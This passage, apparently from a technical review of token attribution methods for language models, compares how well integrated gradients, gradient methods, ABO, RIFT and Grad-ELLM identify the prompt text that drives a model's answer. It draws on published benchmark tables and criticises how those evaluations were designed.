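| Gradient norm | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Gradient times input | 1.7 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| TDD | 2.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| TokenSHAP | 2.7 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| AtMan | 3.1 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| AT2 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 8.2 |
| ABO | 8.8 | 12.1 | 10.7 | 25.2 |

On Mistral, every method separates relevant from irrelevant text better at 10,000 tokens than at 1,000, although the hit ratios fall. On Llama, four methods get worse, including both gradient methods. Llama 2 accepts at most 4,096 tokens, so the longest prompts may have been unusually hard for it.

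The gradient methods still look weak by this measure, but the measure averages over the whole system prompt and question, including many words that may matter little. Zhang and colleagues do not report how high "Yin" ranked, which would matter more to someone who reads only the top few tokens.

The test also assumes that the irrelevant text has no influence, which may not be quite true, because every extra token draws some attention away from the password. If each of 9,900 tokens has a tiny real effect, a faithful method would give them a noticeable total. Replacing parts of the passage and measuring the change in the probability of "Yin" would show how large those effects are.

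### What the test implies for integrated gradients

The tests did not include integrated gradients (IG), so the results are only indirect evidence about it. Even the most closely related method tested, gradient times input, can give scores that differ widely from IG's.

IG's result would also depend on whether one added the signed scores or their absolute values. Small positive and negative scores on the irrelevant text can cancel, but their absolute values accumulate. Zhang and colleagues say only that they scaled the scores to add up to 1, not how they handled the signs.

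An attention sink could even raise IG's hit ratio, because the first tokens belong to the system prompt and any excess score they receive counts as a hit. A method that assigned its entire score to the first token of the system prompt would have a hit ratio of 100 per cent.

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* describes a test that includes IG. Each of its 2,000 prompts joins a piece of a story to a science passage and asks a question that only the science passage answers. The score is the share of attribution on the relevant words of the science passage minus the share on the story. IG scored between −0.41 and −0.28 on four models, which would mean that it put more attribution on the story than on the relevant words. The story comes first, so a bias towards early tokens would lower the score.

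But the paper reports results of 4.25 to 5.10 for HETA, though its results should not exceed 1. Each prompt's scores are supposed to add up to 1, and HETA's are never negative. Until someone explains the discrepancy, IG's figures in the same table are weak evidence too.

### Attention Bias Optimization

ABO came from an experiment with three conflicting passwords, "Yin", "Vin" and "Kin", in one prompt. The model favoured the first. Zhang and colleagues then increased the model's attention to the sentence containing "Vin", which raised the probability of "Vin" from about 14 to 40 per cent and changed the model's answer.

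They made the change by adding a bias to the attention logits, the raw values that a softmax turns into attention weights. Adding α to a token's logit multiplies its weight by exp(α) before the softmax rescales the weights to add up to 1, so a bias of 0.7 roughly doubles a token's weight relative to the others.

ABO gives each prompt token i one bias αᵢ, which applies in every head and layer, and searches for the biases that minimise

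L(α) = −log p(y | x, α) + λ × Σᵢ σ(αᵢ),

where y is the target token, x is the prompt, and p is the probability of y with the biases in place. The function σ(α) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α)) rises from 0 to 1 as α increases. The first term rewards biases that make the target more likely, and the second penalises paying more attention to many tokens at once. The scores come from the final biases. Letting each head and layer have its own bias made the search unstable without improving the scores.

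ABO searches for a small set of tokens that is enough to produce the answer, so its scores measure something different from what IG and ablation measure. If the model already gives "Yin" a probability close to 1, more attention to the password sentence can hardly raise it, so the penalty pushes most biases down. A bias should stop falling when reducing it further would make "Yin" noticeably less likely. If the prompt states the password twice, one copy is enough, and the other could get a low score even though the unaltered model uses both.

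The penalty also gives ABO an advantage on the hit ratio, because it suppresses the many small scores that lower other methods' hit ratios. This advantage matters less in a second experiment, which uses only the ranking of the tokens. Zhang and colleagues removed the lowest-scored tokens from long question-answering prompts and measured how often the model still answered correctly. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-14B in per cent.

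| Tokens removed | Equal scores | Gradient norm | Gradient times input | AT2 | ABO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45.5 | 79.6 | 79.3 | 81.2 | 81.7 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 41.0 | 41.2 | 56.0 | 65.1 |
| 95% | 0.0 | 10.1 | 9.8 | 36.2 | 51.2 |
| 97% | 0.0 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 9.5 | 15.6 |

ABO's lead is large when only 5 or 10 per cent of the tokens remain, but a single gradient does almost as well when half remain. The gradient methods' rankings are therefore far more useful than you would expect from their hit ratios.

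ABO needs at least as much computation as IG, and up to about four times as much. Its search takes 50 to 200 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass, while IG usually takes about 50 such steps. The biases start at random values, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that results vary between runs.

### A proxy based on one path through the attention weights

In *RIFT*, Jin, Dong and Li (2026) also wrote prompts with a known answer, but they didn't assume that the other words had no effect. Each prompt lists records such as "river: M" among unrelated prose and asks for one value. In harder versions, the model has to follow a chain of two records or choose the first of two conflicting values. They replaced each of 12 tokens in a prompt, one at a time, with another of the same type and measured the change in the answer's logit relative to that of an unused letter. They averaged the size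 of this change over two random replacements. They ran a similar test on Wikipedia passages.

RIFT uses only the forward pass that produced the answer and needs no gradients. It treats the model as a network of wires that connect each token in one layer to the same token and later tokens in the next. A wire's conductance is half the attention weight, averaged over heads, plus 0.5 if the wire connects a token to itself. Its resistance is 1 divided by its conductance. RIFT finds the path of least total resistance from each input token to the last position in the final layer, and the token's score is 1 divided by that path's resistance.

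Moving from one token to another adds 4 to a path's length if the attention weight is 0.5 and 200 if it is 0.01, while staying on the same token adds at most 2 per layer. A single low attention weight can therefore rule out a path.

Across four Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models, RIFT's average Spearman correlation with the measured effects was between 0.52 and 0.68, depending on the dataset. The effects measured with two random replacements of the same token correlated at only 0.59 to 0.71, so measurement noise is probably part of the reason RIFT's correlation wasn't higher. Scoring a prompt took 0.9 to 3.4 milliseconds on one processor thread.

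Attention rollout did much worse because it adds up all paths. In a 28-layer model, the token just before the last position has 28 paths to it, and a token 100 places back has about 3 × 10²⁷. Rollout's scores mostly followed this count, so early tokens ranked high whatever they contained. The correlation between these scores and closeness to the end of the prompt was between −0.91 and −0.54.

RIFT does not use the answer, so it gives the same scores whichever token the model picks next. Jin and colleagues limited their main comparisons to methods that need only one forward pass, which excluded IG. Correlations over 12 selected tokens don't show how well RIFT would work on a 10,000-token prompt.

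### How soft perturbation can decide the winner

Soft perturbation uses the size of the tokens' scores, whereas ordinary removal tests use only their ranking. It randomly blanks out parts of each token's embedding, and the token's score determines how much is kept. In the sufficiency version, a token with a score of 0.8 keeps 80 per cent of its embedding on average, and scores from a good attribution method should preserve the model's output. The comprehensiveness version removes more of the embedding from tokens with higher scores, so the output should change if the method is good.

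The size of the scores can then determine which method does better. Suppose three words score 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. On average, the sufficiency test keeps the equivalent of 1.4 words. Halving the scores doesn't change how the words rank, but the test then keeps the equivalent of 0.7 words, so the output will probably change more and the method will look worse.

The 2026 paper that introduced Grad-ELLM, a gradient-based method, reports a large effect of this kind. Its correction adjusts every method's scores so that all methods keep the same average share of the text. The paper repeats the test for shares from 5 to 95 per cent and reports the area under the resulting curve. In the three-word example, scaling both lists to keep 1.2 words would make them identical, as they should be.

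Grad-ELLM takes one forward and one backward pass. At the last position, attention outputs a weighted sum of value vectors, one from each token. The gradient of the target's logit with respect to this output measures how much each number in the output affects the logit. Grad-ELLM takes the dot product of this gradient with each token's value vector, then multiplies the result by how closely the token's key matches the last position's query. It rescales these matches to run from 0 to 1 instead of applying a softmax, which gives many tokens moderately high scores. It then sets negative scores to zero and adds up the scores from several layers.

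The table shows sufficiency test results for Llama-3.1-8B on film reviews. Higher scores are better, but the two tests use different scales. Value zeroing replaces a token's value vectors with zeros and measures the effect.

| Method | Words kept before correction | Result before correction | Result after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |
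| IG | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 | 0.570 |
| Attention, last layer | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |

Random scores ranked second before the correction because they kept the most words. They fell to last after it, and the two methods that had ranked lowest moved to the top.

The next table gives corrected results, averaged over five datasets of reviews, yes-or-no questions and open-ended text. Higher is better in every column.

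| Method | Llama, sufficiency | Llama, comprehensiveness | Mistral, sufficiency | Mistral, comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.919 | 0.454 | 0.520 |
| Gradient times input | 0.504 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.493 |
| IG | 0.504 | 0.864 | 0.458 | 0.499 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.493 | 0.768 | 0.461 | 0.507 |
| Random | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.365 | 0.499 |

IG has no clear advantage over gradient times input on either model. On Mistral, it has the same comprehensiveness as random scores. Grad-ELLM has the best comprehensiveness on both models, but the lowest sufficiency of the four attribution methods in the table.

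Grad-ELLM's lead on Llama depends on one dataset, which consists of yes-or-no questions. Comprehensiveness ranges from about 1.6 to 2.4 there and never exceeds 0.82 on the other four datasets, so that dataset dominates the average. Without it, attention averages 0.57, Grad-ELLM and gradient times input 0.55, IG 0.54 and random scores 0.50. Grad-ELLM's developers also chose the number of layers separately for each dataset and model, using the same measures they reported. This gives Grad-ELLM an advantage over methods run with fixed settings.

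A different method, attention, did best in a test on the classification datasets that removed tokens in order of rank. Both Llama and Mistral changed their label more often when attention ranked the tokens than when Grad-ELLM, gradient times input or IG did.

Other published comparisons may have the same fault as the uncorrected test. For example, *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* uses uncorrected soft perturbation as its main measure of faithfulness, so part of HETA's lead could come from the size of its scores.

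The correction doesn't remove the problem of unnatural inputs, since a half-blanked embedding doesn't match any word. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) found that the ranking of methods, including IG, also depends on how the important words are replaced. The rankings were consistent when another model rewrote those words into natural alternatives, but they differed significantly when the researchers erased or masked them.

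### Proxies that have faced neither test

Researchers have tested IG with corrected soft perturbation and also on classifiers whose relevant words were known. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) planted shortcut words in training texts so that the researchers knew which words a classifier should rely on. This guards against a problem with hand-written prompts, where a model may not use the words that its testers expect. Planting the shortcuts lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 points. The paper tested IG, the gradient, gradient times input and LIME.

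The table shows which of the main proxies have faced each kind of test.

| Proxy | Known relevant words | Corrected soft perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm, gradient times input | Hidden password and planted shortcuts | Yes |
| Attention weights | Hidden password, for rollout | Yes, for the last layer |
| AT2 | Hidden password | No |
| NormXLogit | BLiMP sentences | No |
| ZIP score | Prompts with a key word | No |
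| Watchful's prompt embeddings, VISTA | No | No |
| Response embeddings, including DBSA | No | No |
| Jacobian Scopes, layer-wise target propagation | No | No |
| Empirical Explainers | No | No |
| Smaller models, as in AttriBoT | No | No |

Of the proxies that have not been tested on cases where the relevant text is known, AttriBoT comes closest to such a test. It was compared with sentences that people had marked as necessary, but the model may have used other sentences.

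The password test would be easy to run on Watchful's method. A 1,000-token prompt needs 1,001 embeddings, or about a million tokens, which would have cost about 10 cents at OpenAI's 2023 price for embeddings. A stricter version would hide passwords for two places in the prompt and change only which password the question is about. A faithful method's highest scores should then move from one password to the other. Watchful's scores could change only to the extent that the new question changes the embedding of the whole prompt.
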